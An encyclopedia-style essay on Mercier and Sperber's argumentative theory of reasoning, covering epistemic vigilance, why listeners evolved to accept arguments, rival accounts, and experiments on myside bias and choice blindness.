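# The argumentative theory of reasoning and persuasion by strong arguments

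## What the argumentative theory of reasoning claims

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a hypothesis in cognitive science about why humans can reason. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that the ability evolved mainly to help speakers convince others with arguments and to help listeners evaluate those arguments before accepting what they hear. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they contrast this proposal with an older view, that reasoning exists to help individuals know more and decide better. That view goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, and most psychologists who had written on the matter still seemed to share it.

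The older view is hard to reconcile with what psychologists have found since the 1960s, when they began giving people small logic problems that most of them failed. In the best known of these, the Wason selection task, participants see four cards, for instance E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and asks which cards they must turn over to test it. People tend to choose the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing on the back of the 4 could. About one participant in ten gets this right.

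Yet people argue with one another competently. Mercier and Sperber cite a study in which Lauren Resnick and her colleagues recorded debates among groups of three people who disagreed about an issue. The participants built complex arguments, recognised the structure of their opponents' arguments, and attacked both the parts and the whole. In another study, nearly all the mock jurors could find arguments against a verdict that differed from their own.

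So the failures are hard to attribute to a general lack of ability. They also tend to favor the reasoner's own view. In a 2017 interview with The Monkey Cage, *Most of what you think you know about human reasoning is wrong*, Mercier pointed out that a mechanism for reaching sounder beliefs should look for reasons its owner might be mistaken and apply strict standards to reasons on its owner's side. People mostly do the reverse, finding support for their first hunch and accepting it even when it is weak.

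### Inference, reasoning and argument

Mercier and Sperber start from a distinction that people blur in everyday speech. Inference is the process by which the mind produces new information from information it already has. For example, someone who sees a glass tip over the edge of a table expects it to break. Perception and the control of movement depend on inference as much as thought does. The process is unconscious, so people may notice the conclusion but never the steps. Mercier and Sperber call a belief formed this way intuitive, meaning that the person holds it without being aware of any reasons for it.

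Reasoning is a special and much rarer kind of inference, in which a person reaches or accepts a conclusion while attending to the reasons for it. An argument is a stated conclusion together with stated reasons for accepting it, rather than a process. Its steps need not match the mental steps by which anyone reached the conclusion, and Mercier and Sperber agree with the philosopher Gilbert Harman that confusing the two is a common and serious mistake.

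Their example is Descartes's "I think therefore I am". Nearly everyone believes intuitively that they exist, without having looked for a reason. Anyone who does look for one will probably find Descartes's argument convincing, because it seems plain that one could not consistently assert "I think" and deny "I am". Philosophers still dispute why the argument is good, and most people who accept it see that the conclusion follows but could not explain why.

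The theory therefore holds that judgments about whether a reason is good are themselves intuitive. A person can back up one argument with another, but at some point has to see, without further argument, that the premises support the conclusion. *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, a Philosophy Now review of the pair's later book, links this view to a short comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll that shows the alternative. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses the conclusion until Achilles adds a further premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion. When Achilles adds it, the Tortoise asks for another premise to connect all of these to the conclusion, and so on without end.

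Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning draws on one intuitive mechanism among many, which deals only with the relation between reasons and conclusions. They reject the view, common in psychology, that the mind is divided into a fast, intuitive "system 1" and a slow, deliberate "system 2" that corrects it. The mechanism looks like a general intelligence only because arguments can be about anything. Sperber, in *Metarepresentations in an Evolutionary Perspective* (2000), compared it to the grammar checker in a word processor, which is a specialised tool even though it can process sentences on every topic. If the sense that an argument is strong is an intuition, a listener has no higher faculty to confirm it and can only rely on further intuitions about further arguments.

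### What "main function" means

The theory is a claim about the function of reasoning, in the biologist's sense of "function". A function of a trait is an effect that helped organisms with the trait survive and reproduce, and so explains why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions, one of which may be the main one. Mercier and Sperber use the human foot as their example. People both walk and run on their feet, but they set the whole sole on the ground, which suits walking better than running. This is strong evidence that walking is the foot's main function.

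Mercier and Sperber make the same limited claim for reasoning. They assert that its design, including its apparent defects, fits arguing better than solitary thought. People can also use reasoning to correct a mistaken hunch or to cope with something new, and these benefits may have played some part in its evolution. Rival accounts dispute different parts of the theory. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, allows that reasoning may have begun as argument but holds that people's capacity for reflection and decision-making later came to depend on it. *The enduring enigma of reason* contests the evolutionary details, including the idea that a bias towards one's own side is an adaptation.

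### Epistemic vigilance

A creature that learns most of what it knows from others can gain a great deal but can also be badly misled. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental checks that receivers, the people judging a message, apply to sources and messages to avoid being misinformed. Vigilance is compatible with trust and is the opposite of blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each is partly watching where the others are going.

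One of the two main checks concerns the source, namely whether the speaker is competent and means well. Both can vary with the subject and the occasion. In one of the paper's examples, Joan may be a reliable guide to Japanese prints but less reliable when she has a print to sell.

The other check is whether a claim fits what the receiver already believes. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You also know that medical training takes many years. You will either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, whichever is easier. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know, so receivers save effort by comparing it only with the few beliefs that came to mind while they were working out what the speaker meant.

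### How an argument gets past distrust

Both checks can lead a receiver to reject something true. A speaker who knows that the receiver won't simply take her word for a conclusion can offer premises that the receiver already believes or will accept on her word. She can then show that accepting the conclusion along with the premises is more coherent than accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion.

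Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with two friends gossiping about a third. Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she just says so. Instead, she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits but not connected them with the question. When he does, he starts to think it likely that Steve has a girlfriend there. He changes his mind because he sees the force of the reason, without having to rely on Barbara's authority.

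*An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (Sperber, 2001) gives a more extreme case. A notorious liar, whose word nobody would trust on anything, could still convince an audience of a mathematical truth by setting out a clear proof, because the audience can check every step.

The liar's proof requires no trust because the audience does not have to take any part of it on the liar's word. Barbara's argument is only partly like this. If Andy has not noticed the trips to New York, he has to believe her about them, so he trusts her about a premise rather than about the conclusion. Most arguments about the world also depend partly on trust.

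### Predictions

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that an evolutionary story of this sort is easy to invent, so they derive predictions that experimenters can test on living people. They add that the theory should be rejected if reasoning turns out to be better suited to some other function.

The theory predicts that people are good at evaluating arguments, at least when someone is genuinely trying to convince them. Mercier and Sperber cite modus tollens, the inference from "if there is a vowel, there is an even number" and "there is no even number" to "there is no vowel". In abstract tests, an average of 40 percent of participants fail to make this inference, but people make it easily when they need it to assess something another person has told them. Although the theory would be hard to defend if people were bad at evaluating arguments, this evidence does not favour it over its competitors,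 since people might also evaluate arguments well if reasoning were a tool for private thought.

The production of arguments, by contrast, should be biased. A person who wants to convince an opponent needs reasons for her own side and has little use for reasons against it. The 2011 article calls this bias by its usual name, confirmation bias, but "myside bias" is more exact, because people favour their own views and are quite ready to disconfirm anybody else's. A listener who only wants to be well informed has no such motive, so evaluation should be much more even-handed than production. In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that speakers should be lazy about their own arguments, offering the first reason that comes to mind and improving it only if someone objects, while listeners should be demanding.

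If both predictions hold, reasoning should work best in discussion among people who disagree and want the right answer, because they will scrutinize each other's biased arguments.

The theory's last prediction is that reasoning should push people towards the option that is easiest to justify, even when another is better, because they reason in order to be ready to defend themselves. Mercier and Sperber take one illustration from the consumer researcher Itamar Simonson. His participants chose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one, and picked each fairly often. He then offered some of them a third beer, which cost more than the good one and was no better. This gave them no information about the first two, but more people now chose the good beer, which they could defend as the same quality at a lower price. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee, 68 percent of participants chose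 a large chocolate in the shape of a cockroach over a small heart-shaped one, although more than half expected to enjoy the heart more. Size and price are easier to defend as reasons for choosing a chocolate than disgust at its shape.

Such cases are probably uncommon. Mercier and Sperber grant that reasoning usually leads to good decisions, because good decisions tend to be easy to justify. They also grant that other theories make most of the same predictions, but claim that theirs better explains why the pattern exists. Their position on bias is a little unclear. They write that true confirmation bias should occur only in argumentative situations, and shortly afterwards that finding it only in argumentative settings would count against their theory. The two statements are consistent if thinking alone about a disputed opinion counts as rehearsing for an argument, which is how they treat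 it. That reading is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute with evidence about people thinking alone.

### Development of the theory

Sperber first proposed the idea in 2000, as a speculation near the end of a chapter on how people think about other people's thoughts. He predicted that people would do better on a logical task when scrutinising an argument meant to persuade them than when judging the same argument in the abstract. In a 2001 paper he developed the idea of a conflict of interest between speakers and listeners, and in a 2011 article he and Mercier brought in the experimental literature.

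In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber widened the claim by adding justification as a second social function of reason alongside argument. People depend on cooperation, and so on their reputation as partners. This gives them a motive to explain and justify what they have done, and gives observers a motive to examine the excuses. Mercier and Sperber therefore prefer to call the enlarged theory "interactionist". In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier, writing alone, turned to listeners and argued that people are much harder to fool than popular accounts of propaganda and advertising suggest.

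### Evidential and persuasive strength

That optimism depends on what "strong argument" means. An argument's evidential strength is how much it should sway a well-informed, reasonable listener, while its persuasive strength is how much it actually sways the people who hear it. Suppose Steve's employer has opened an office in New York and sends him there every week, and Barbara knows this but doesn't tell Andy. Andy finds her argument just as convincing as before, but it is now very weak evidence, because Steve would be making the trips whether or not he had a girlfriend.

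The theory gives some reason to expect the two kinds of strength to go together, because listeners who reject bad arguments force speakers to find better ones. But Sperber noticed early on that an argument only has to withstand as much checking as the audience is likely to give it, which is a lower standard than the listener's ideal. Checking takes effort, and listeners often have to do it at the speed of speech, on arguments that leave many steps unstated. Where a problem has no provable solution, Mercier and Sperber expect good arguments to win, but they add that this may not be enough for the truth to win.

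In an ordinary argument, three things limit how much more persuasive a speaker can be than her evidence warrants. She usually believes what she is defending, she has a limited number of reasons available, and her opponent is looking for what she left out. A persuader who could find a strong argument for either side of almost any question, and who chose a side before looking, would escape the first two limits and, in a private conversation, the third. Would a listener who responds to good arguments be safer with such a persuader than one who ignores them, or easier to lead?

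## Why distrustful listeners would evolve to accept arguments

Listeners who were never persuaded by arguments would be hard to deceive with them, so the argumentative theory has to explain why evolution did not make everyone that way. The explanation starts from the principle that communication in any species lasts only if both senders and receivers benefit on average. Sending messages and attending to them both take effort, so whichever side did not benefit would evolve to stop.

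Mercier and Sperber take this condition from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier compared receivers who hear mostly noise to cave-dwelling animals, which may lose their sight because they have no use for it.

The condition only has to hold on average, so communication can survive many lies if the true messages are valuable enough. It can also survive between enemies. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which biologists call stotting. An old, sick or injured gazelle can't do it, so the jump is reliable evidence that the gazelle would outrun the dogs. The signal saves both the gazelle and the dogs the energy of a pointless chase.

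### Costly signals and cheap words

Stotting, the high leaping of a gazelle that has seen a predator, is a costly signal, one that an animal can hardly produce unless the message is true. The peacock's tail and the deer's antlers are similar evidence of strength, because weak animals find them harder to bear. Saying something is very occasionally proof that it is true, as when somebody says "I am not mute". But most of what people tell one another is about things other than their own strength, such as whether the river is safe to cross, where the game has gone or who broke a promise, and lying about them takes no more physical effort than telling the truth.

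Receivers therefore have to do some checking themselves. Sperber and colleagues think the main danger comes from speakers' interests rather than their incompetence. If speakers only made honest mistakes, watching for them might not be worth the effort. But people's interests rarely coincide exactly, and a speaker will sometimes do best by misleading the listener.

Listeners could protect themselves by believing only people who have proved reliable. But they would miss a lot of information, because strangers, rivals and known liars are sometimes right. Speakers would also lose whenever they had something true and important to tell someone who didn't trust them. Both sides would benefit if listeners had a way to evaluate messages that depended less on who sent them.

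Arguments give distrustful listeners a way to accept a claim without relying on trust in the speaker. Listeners already check whether a claim fits with what they believe, and a speaker can use this by showing them that it does. Mercier and Sperber call arguing an "honest display" strategy because it lets listeners inspect the reasons. A dishonest speaker can still offer a bad argument and hope that nobody notices, argue over her listeners' heads, or mix in appeals to emotion.

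Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a checkable argument can substitute for trust. Trouche, Shao and Mercier gave people equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted a great deal, and the source did not seem to affect how they rated the arguments. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) call this result preliminary, and they expect trust to matter in other ways. Listeners will put more effort into understanding the reasons of somebody they respect, and an employee may applaud the boss's silly argument without believing it.

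Mercier told Wiblin that our ancestors probably became more open to what others told them, rather than starting out gullible and learning suspicion through an arms race. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to help them find something, because they live among others whom they have little reason to trust. If the last common ancestor was similar, early humans began as sceptics and could safely become more open as their checks improved. This is an extrapolation from one living species, as Mercier more or less concedes. In 2011 he and Sperber had written of "a kind of arms race" in some cultures between arguing and evaluating. That is compatible with his later account, since speakers and listeners could both become more sophisticated while listeners accepted more and more.

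### When checking an argument pays

A small example makes the listener's side of the bargain more exact. Its numbers are purely illustrative and come from no study.

Suppose that 40 percent of the claims a listener can't take on trust are true. She gains 1 unit by accepting a true claim, loses 1 by accepting a false one, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting a claim. Accepting all of these claims gives her an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 units per claim, and rejecting them all gives her 0, so if she has no other options, she should stop listening.

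Now suppose that speakers offer arguments, and that inspecting one costs her 0.05. Arguments for true claims pass her inspection 80 percent of the time and arguments for false claims pass 20 percent of the time. If she accepts whatever passes, her average payoff is

(0.4 × 0.8) − (0.6 × 0.2) − 0.05 = +0.15.

The listener now benefits from listening. Speakers with something true to say also benefit, because she accepts four out of five of their claims, whereas before she accepted none.

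The result depends heavily on how often false claims pass. If they pass 60 percent of the time, the payoff is 0.32 − 0.36 − 0.05 = −0.09. This is better than believing everything but worse than ignoring everyone, even though she still accepts true claims more often than false ones. She breaks even when 45 percent of false claims pass. So a listener may have some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones and still lose by relying on it.

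For the general case, let *p* be the share of claims that are true, *h* the rate at which true claims pass, *f* the rate at which false claims pass, *G* the gain from accepting a truth, *L* the loss from accepting a falsehood, and *c* the cost of inspection. Checking beats rejecting everything when

*p* × *h* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* + *c*.

If inspection took no effort, this would mean that *h*/*f* had to exceed (1 − *p*)*L*/*pG*. The ratio *h*/*f* is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an argument is to pass if the claim is true than if it is false. In the example, it has to be above 1.5 if inspection takes no effort, and above about 1.8 once the listener's effort is included.

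Checking must also beat accepting everything. For that, the losses she avoids by catching false claims have to outweigh the gains she misses by turning away true ones, plus the cost:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *L* > *p* × (1 − *h*) × *G* + *c*.

With pass rates of 80 and 20 percent, both conditions hold when between 25 and 75 percent of the claims are true. Above that range the listener does better to take the speaker's word, and below it not to listen. This seems roughly true of everyday life. Mercier says in the interview that when his wife tells him she is at home tonight, he simply believes her. A proof extends the range downwards, because if false claims never passed, inspection would be worthwhile even when only slightly more than one claim in sixteen was true. This is why Sperber's notorious liar can still convince people of a theorem.

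The inequalities assume that rejecting a claim does the listener no harm, although ignoring a true warning about a predator could be fatal. They also assume that all claims are equally important and equally easy to inspect. Listeners don't need to know any of the quantities, since natural selection could favour people who behaved as if they did, but only if conditions stayed roughly the same for a long time.

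The most doubtful assumption is that speakers do not adapt. They partly control the rate *f*, and a persuader who searches for arguments that get past listeners can push it above the break-even point. But careful listeners can also change what speakers do. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to a speaker and the effort of making an argument subtracts 0.3 from her payoff. If honest speakers' arguments pass 80 percent of the time and deceivers' pass 20 percent, an honest speaker expects 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and a deceiver expects 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the deceiver keeps quiet and the share of true claims rises. The argument then acts partly as a costly signal, because it takes both speakers the same effort but the honest one is more likely to be accepted.

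### Reasoning for thought and planning

None of this shows that reasoning was more useful in conversation than elsewhere. The 2011 article was published with commentaries by other researchers, several of whom thought it had overlooked how reasoning helps a person thinking alone.

Darcia Narvaez, a psychologist, pointed out that our ancestors had to decide when to move to the next foraging ground and, after a bad hunt, what to do differently the next day. Evans added that learning only lets an animal repeat what has worked before, which is little help with a new problem. He suggested that politicians have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 because they could foresee the consequences. He also stressed that people who are good at solving novel problems tend to score well on general intelligence and working memory, which fits a broad capacity for thinking better than a special tool for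 debate.

Mercier and Sperber reply that reasoning takes a lot of effort and often fails, so occasional successes are not enough to explain why it exists. It creates new mistakes, and people tend to use it to rationalise their hunches rather than correct them. They also argue that much of what the critics describe isn't what they mean by reasoning, since imagining a future situation or planning a route need not involve any reasons. What psychologists call "system 2" may be several mechanisms, for reasoning, planning, imagination and strategic thinking, that all use working memory. This would explain why the abilities go together.

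The appeal to definitions works for some planning but not all of it. A forager who pictures the dry riverbed and feels uneasy about staying has made a plan without reasons. But if she thinks that the river is low, so the fish will have gone, so the camp should move, she has attended to reasons for a conclusion for her own use. Mercier and Sperber are probably right that intuition guides the vast majority of actions, but the few remaining decisions may have mattered most for survival.

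Mascarenhas (2019) is broadly sympathetic to the theory but suspects that the view it argues against is partly a straw man, because psychologists who study "reasoning" often mean inference in general, most of which does serve the individual. Mercier and Sperber answer that they were attacking a narrower claim, that deliberate thinking exists mainly to correct intuitions and improve private decisions. They find this claim in some of the writings of Kahneman, Stanovich and Evans.

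In choices between beers, Simonson found that adding a poor third option makes a similar but better one more popular. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb report that this effect grew when people had to justify their choice to others, as the argumentative theory predicts, but disappeared when the experimenters got people thinking about regret instead. Connolly and Reb suggest that regret makes people justify the choice to themselves and reason in a more balanced way. Mercier and Sperber reply that mechanisms for avoiding regret are not reasoning. That is correct if regret made people consult their feelings, but not if it made them weigh the reasons more evenly, and we can't tell from the choices alone which of these happened.

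### Argument first, private thought later

In a more modest rival account, reasoning began as argument and later took on another use. Evans thinks this kind of change, which biologists call exaptation, may have happened to reasoning.

The philosopher Keith Frankish suggests that private reasoning may be public argument that has moved into inner speech. People reason by following rules of inference, which could be about abstract logical structures or about words. If they are about words, this origin is likely, because children could pick up such rules just by arguing with their peers, whereas abstract rules would probably need teaching. Frankish thinks reasoning of this kind works fairly well in private, since sound arguments tend to be convincing and good decisions tend to be defensible. Even its bias may help the individual by protecting settled opinions from constant second thoughts.

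Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran draw a similar view from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which reasoning keeps the form of a dialogue but serves to reach new conclusions. They also defend the people who chose the chocolate cockroach over the chocolate heart. Mercier and Sperber had called this choice certainly wrong, but the cockroach was four times as heavy, and an ancestor who put up with an ugly shape to get more food would have done well.

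Research by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn shows that skills learned in debate can carry over to solitary reasoning. She and her colleagues had middle school students debate one another electronically for months. Afterwards, the students wrote essays on a new topic by themselves, and they discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides more often than a matched group at the same school. The need for months of organised practice also fits Mercier and Sperber's view that balanced solitary reasoning is an acquired skill.

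Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning has private uses, just as people use their mouths to play wind instruments, but they count a use as a biological function only if it contributes enough to survival and reproduction. This standard is fair, but it is just as hard for their own theory to meet, because nobody has measured how much winning arguments contributed either. Both sides think reasoning began with argument, and they disagree only about what sustained it afterwards.

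### Showing off and agreeing on plans

Other accounts also treat reasoning as social but give it a different purpose. Jean-Louis Dessalles objects that natural selection does not favor a behavior because it improves a group's shared knowledge, so a speaker who corrects other people's beliefs must get some benefit herself. He proposes that the benefit is status. In his account, people first used consistency checks to catch liars, then learned to argue so they could defend themselves when they seemed to have contradicted themselves. People could gain status by displaying either skill. This would explain why people argue so much about trivial things. Dessalles suspects that his fellow commentators were also more eager to show their skill at finding flaws than to improve scientific knowledge.

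Mercier and Sperber reply that speakers argue for whatever it benefits them to have others believe, which is often the truth, for example when people are coordinating a joint action. The status theory also has trouble explaining why people settle for the first passable argument. This makes sense if they want to convince somebody, but it is a poor way to impress them. Reasoning, they write, is "more like a crow's than a peacock's tail". They admit that people do argue for display in academic life, so the comparison fits conversation better.

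According to an announcement by Carnegie Mellon University, the philosopher Andy Norman's paper *Why We Reason* (2016) proposes that reason evolved to align people's mental states with the world and with one another. Giving reasons allowed our ancestors to build the shared outlooks they needed for collective life, such as when they hunted together. Norman's model expands on the argumentative theory.

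The idea is most attractive when the question has no correct answer. Suppose that two hunters have to decide who will drive the deer and who will wait. Either arrangement might work, but both hunters need to commit to the same one, and a hunter who has merely given in may abandon the plan when it starts to rain. They would be more likely to keep to the plan if both accepted the reasons for it than if one had simply prevailed over the other.

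Mercier and Sperber can accept much of this. In 2011 they already wrote that communication helps people set common goals and divide duties, and that argument is especially good at overcoming disagreements between relative equals. They are more resistant to the related idea that reasons evolved to mark who belongs with whom. When Karolina Prochownik suggested that reasons help people recognise allies and build a group identity, Mercier and Sperber replied that plain opinions, expressions of approval and religious or political badges do this too, so this use can't explain what is special about reasons.

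That reply is convincing against the badge theory but doesn't answer Norman's, since hunters can't use a badge to decide who should wait for the deer. One of Mercier and Sperber's favourite examples fits both accounts, because it could be called either persuasion or alignment. Twelve Quakers who wanted to abolish slavery might have talked themselves into demanding immediate emancipation, which was unrealistic at the time. Instead they settled on ending the British slave trade, perhaps because they agreed about the goal and disagreed about how to reach it.

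### Whether reasoning is one mechanism

All these accounts assume that reasoning is a single trait with its own evolutionary history. If it is instead a mixture of general intelligence, language and habits learned at school, natural selection had no separate reasoning trait to shape for arguing.

Several reviewers of the 2017 book doubted the claim that reason is a "module", a specialised mental mechanism. Sterelny, in *Why reason?* (2018), found the evolutionary case persuasive but not this claim. Chater and Oaksford, in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled* (2018), agreed that reasoning is a kind of intuition, but asked in what sense it could be a module. They also asked how an individual's rationality relates to the rationality that comes out of interaction between individuals.

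In *Why a modular approach to reason?*, Mercier and Sperber reply that objections in principle to a mind full of modules depend on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's definition, under which a module works largely cut off from everything else a person knows. Psychologists and biologists have made good use of other definitions. For Mercier and Sperber, a module draws intuitive inferences in its own domain, and reason is a module whose domain is reasons. This looser definition makes the claim that reason is a module easier to believe but harder to test.

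Chater and Oaksford's question about individuals and interaction is more serious for the stability argument. A listener benefits from arguments only if she can already tell good ones from bad ones, and she can't get that ability from conversation alone. Mercier and Sperber come close to an answer in their reply to Cathal O'Madagain, who thinks they underrate culture. O'Madagain points out that nobody could reinvent modern mathematics alone, and that children learn to discount "everybody does it" because a parent shows them what is wrong with it. Mercier and Sperber agree that proofs are cultural achievements, but they reply that a student can understand a proof only if she can grasp each step, using inferences she could already make and that the proof puts in a new order.

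On this view, listeners judge arguments by the standards they use in ordinary inference. They can therefore judge arguments only as well as their intuitions about the subject allow, so they will accept a larger share of false claims on some topics than on others.

Mercier and Sperber suggest that people generally learn to evaluate arguments without being taught but need a lot of feedback to learn to produce them. A child, for example, has to find out that "because I want it" is not a good enough reason to take a sibling's toy. *The enduring enigma of reason* suggests that social and cultural surroundings may tune both skills. If so, some of what looks like evolved design could come from growing up among people who argue.

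### What present-day evidence can establish

The accounts make some different predictions that can be tested on living people. Disagreement should trigger reasoning if reasoning is for argument, whereas difficult or important problems should trigger it if it is for private thought. Mercier and Sperber note that paying people to solve the selection task, a card puzzle, may make them reason more but leaves them just as biased. This supports their account, though private thinking is unlikely to have evolved for problems of this sort.

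Wim De Neys offers contrary evidence. People who get logic problems wrong still take longer over the ones where logic conflicts with their beliefs, so they seem to notice that something is wrong even when there is nobody to argue with. But people can notice a conflict without attending to a reason, and intuition might be enough to explain it.

A better test is to compare the same people as speakers and as listeners. If reasoning is for private thought, it is not obvious why they would be biased in one role and fair in the other. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran saw a tension within the argumentative theory here, because a tool for persuasion should make people in groups better at defending their views, rather than more willing to change them. Mercier and Sperber reply that persuasion is only half of reasoning's function, since arguments would have been pointless if nobody could evaluate them.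 This reply is not an evasion, because the theory predicts in advance that people will be biased as speakers and fair as listeners.

Norman's account would gain support if speakers shifted towards their listeners' views as readily as they tried to change them. The status theory would gain support if people argued more carefully in front of onlookers than when alone with the person they were trying to convince. The view that reasoning began as argument and later acquired private uses is the hardest to distinguish from Mercier and Sperber's, because it predicts much the same behaviour.

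Even clear results would leave the historical question open, because claims about biological function are about the past. The shape of the foot is strong evidence that it evolved for walking, because anatomists know what walking and running require and can compare feet across species. Mercier and Sperber see no evidence that other animals reason, and they accept that archaeology can hardly show whether early humans argued. Anthropologists have often seen people arguing in small-scale societies, which suggests that the habit is old but doesn't show how it affected survival. Narvaez adds that most psychological studies use participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which hold less than 12 percent of the world's population.

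Evidence from living people can therefore count against an evolutionary account more easily than it can establish one. If solitary reasoning had turned out to be balanced and reliable, that would have been strong evidence against the argumentative theory. Since it often isn't, there is a good case that reasoning today suits argument better than solitary thought, but more than one evolutionary history could have led to that. The stability argument doesn't establish which one occurred, because it shows only that accepting arguments could have benefited listeners. Even if it is right about the past, it implies only that listeners gained on average from the speakers they had then.

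## How people produce arguments for their own side

The argumentative theory predicts that speakers will show myside bias and be lazy about the quality of their reasons. Mercier and Sperber think this laziness usually serves the speaker well.

Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), illustrates this with a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between an apartment in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Martin prefers Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah could object that hers would be longer, that she would have to travel at rush hour, or that she has put up with the longer commute for years. Martin could prepare an answer to each of these, but she will probably raise only one or two. If she says her commute would be longer, he can reply that she goes to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. His case is then as strong as if he had foreseen the objection, and he has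 done less work.

Bias can also save effort. If Martin looks for the advantages of Brooklyn and Sarah looks for those of Soho, each can leave the other to find the flaws. Each also searches where they know most, since Martin knows more about his own commute than Sarah does. Mercier and Sperber argue that this division of labour is much more efficient than having every member of a group examine every option carefully. But it works only if people disagree, because otherwise nobody raises the objections that a lazy speaker is counting on.

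### What Perkins and Kuhn found

People seemed to argue poorly in early studies described by Mercier and Sperber. David Perkins (1985) asked participants whether restoring the military draft would significantly increase America's ability to influence world events, and Deanna Kuhn (1991) asked about the causes of school failure. Participants thought for a few minutes and then defended their view to the experimenter. They tended to offer a plausible story about how things might work instead of evidence. Their arguments were rather superficial, and they generally failed to anticipate counterarguments or think of replies.

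Perkins and Kuhn regarded participants' failure to give counterarguments as very serious. Mercier and Sperber blame much of the poor performance on the interviews. Participants had little evidence to draw on, and when later studies provided some, people preferred it to explanation alone. The experimenter also never challenged them, so they had no reason to improve on their first attempt. When Kuhn and her colleagues later had people debate a topic, the participants used better arguments afterwards.

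In one experiment, every participant quickly found counterarguments to someone else's claim. This suggests that when people struggle to find counterarguments to their own claims, the reason is not simply that they are unable to think of any.

Motivation makes a similar difference in the Wason selection task, a four-card logic puzzle. Researchers gave participants rules stating that all members of some group had a certain trait. When the participant belonged to the group and the trait was unflattering, more than half chose the cards that could prove the rule wrong. In every other version, fewer than a fifth did. All the versions had the same logic, so most of the people who failed probably could have refuted the rule but didn't want to.

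### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

These comparisons involve different people and different arguments. A cleaner test would have the same person judge the same argument twice, once as its author and once as its audience. A technique called choice blindness makes this possible by leading people to believe they gave an answer they didn't give.

*What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?* (Peters, 2020) describes an earlier use of the technique, in which 160 people stated how far they agreed with various moral principles. The experimenter then secretly reversed the meaning of some of the statements. Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one reversal, and they tended to defend the position they now thought they held. Their bias apparently favoured whichever view they took to be their own.

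In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) applied the technique to logic problems. In their first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. The experimenters then showed them each problem again, reminded them of their own answer, gave them an answer and an argument from "another participant", and let them change their mind.

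On the fourth problem, the experimenters presented each participant's own answer and argument as another person's, and the reminder of the participant's answer showed one they had not given. Participants who had answered correctly saw the most common wrong answer attributed to them, and those who had answered wrongly saw the right one.

When the experimenters explained the trick afterwards, 47 percent of participants said they had not noticed it. Of these, 56 percent had rejected their own argument and kept the answer the experimenters had attributed to them. They rejected 66 percent of their arguments for invalid answers, but only 41 percent of their arguments for valid ones.

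The second experiment, with 174 people, began with an extra round in which participants gave a fast, intuitive answer to each problem. They then had to justify each answer and could change it, which let the researchers see whether producing an argument made people examine their answers. It mostly didn't, since 141 participants kept their first answer to the critical problem and only 23 changed it. Participants abandoned right answers (13 percent) about as often as wrong ones (17 percent).

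The experimenters then used the same trick, and 54 percent of participants did not notice. Among those who missed it, 58 percent rejected their own argument this time. The rate was 69 percent for those who had argued for an invalid answer and 43 percent for those who had argued for a valid one. Participants had already seen the problems twice before the trick, so practice alone is unlikely to explain why they became more critical.

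The main weakness is that the analysis left out everyone who claimed to have noticed the trick. These people were better at the problems. In the first experiment, 64 percent of those who had answered correctly noticed it, against 41 percent of those who had not. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover article about the study, suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention. Trouche and colleagues point out that only 32 percent of those who claimed to have noticed could identify the altered problem, so many of them may have been fooled as well. That doesn't remove the concern about who was left, but inattention alone would not make people reject bad arguments more often than good ones.

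The experiment also changed two things at once, because participants thought both that the argument came from somebody else and that it contradicted their own answer. Trouche and colleagues accept that disagreement matters, because people are also lenient with other people's arguments when they like the conclusion. The result is therefore better evidence of a difference between how people treat their own side and the other side than of a difference between producing and evaluating arguments.

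The participants were not especially good judges of arguments either. They accepted arguments for valid answers about 1.7 times as often as arguments for invalid ones in the first experiment, and about 1.9 times as often in the second. They did much better at judging arguments than at writing them, but they still accepted about a third of the arguments for invalid answers.

### Choosing what is easy to defend

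People show myside bias only when they already favor a side. When their intuitions conflict or are weak, they tend to pick whatever is easiest to justify, as Simonson's beer drinkers did. Psychologists call this reason-based choice. Mercier and Sperber describe a more surprising example, an experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir.

Participants imagined that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to play again on the same terms. Most accepted if they knew the result of the first game, whether they had won or lost, but most refused if they didn't know it. This looks irrational, because they would have accepted whichever result they learned.

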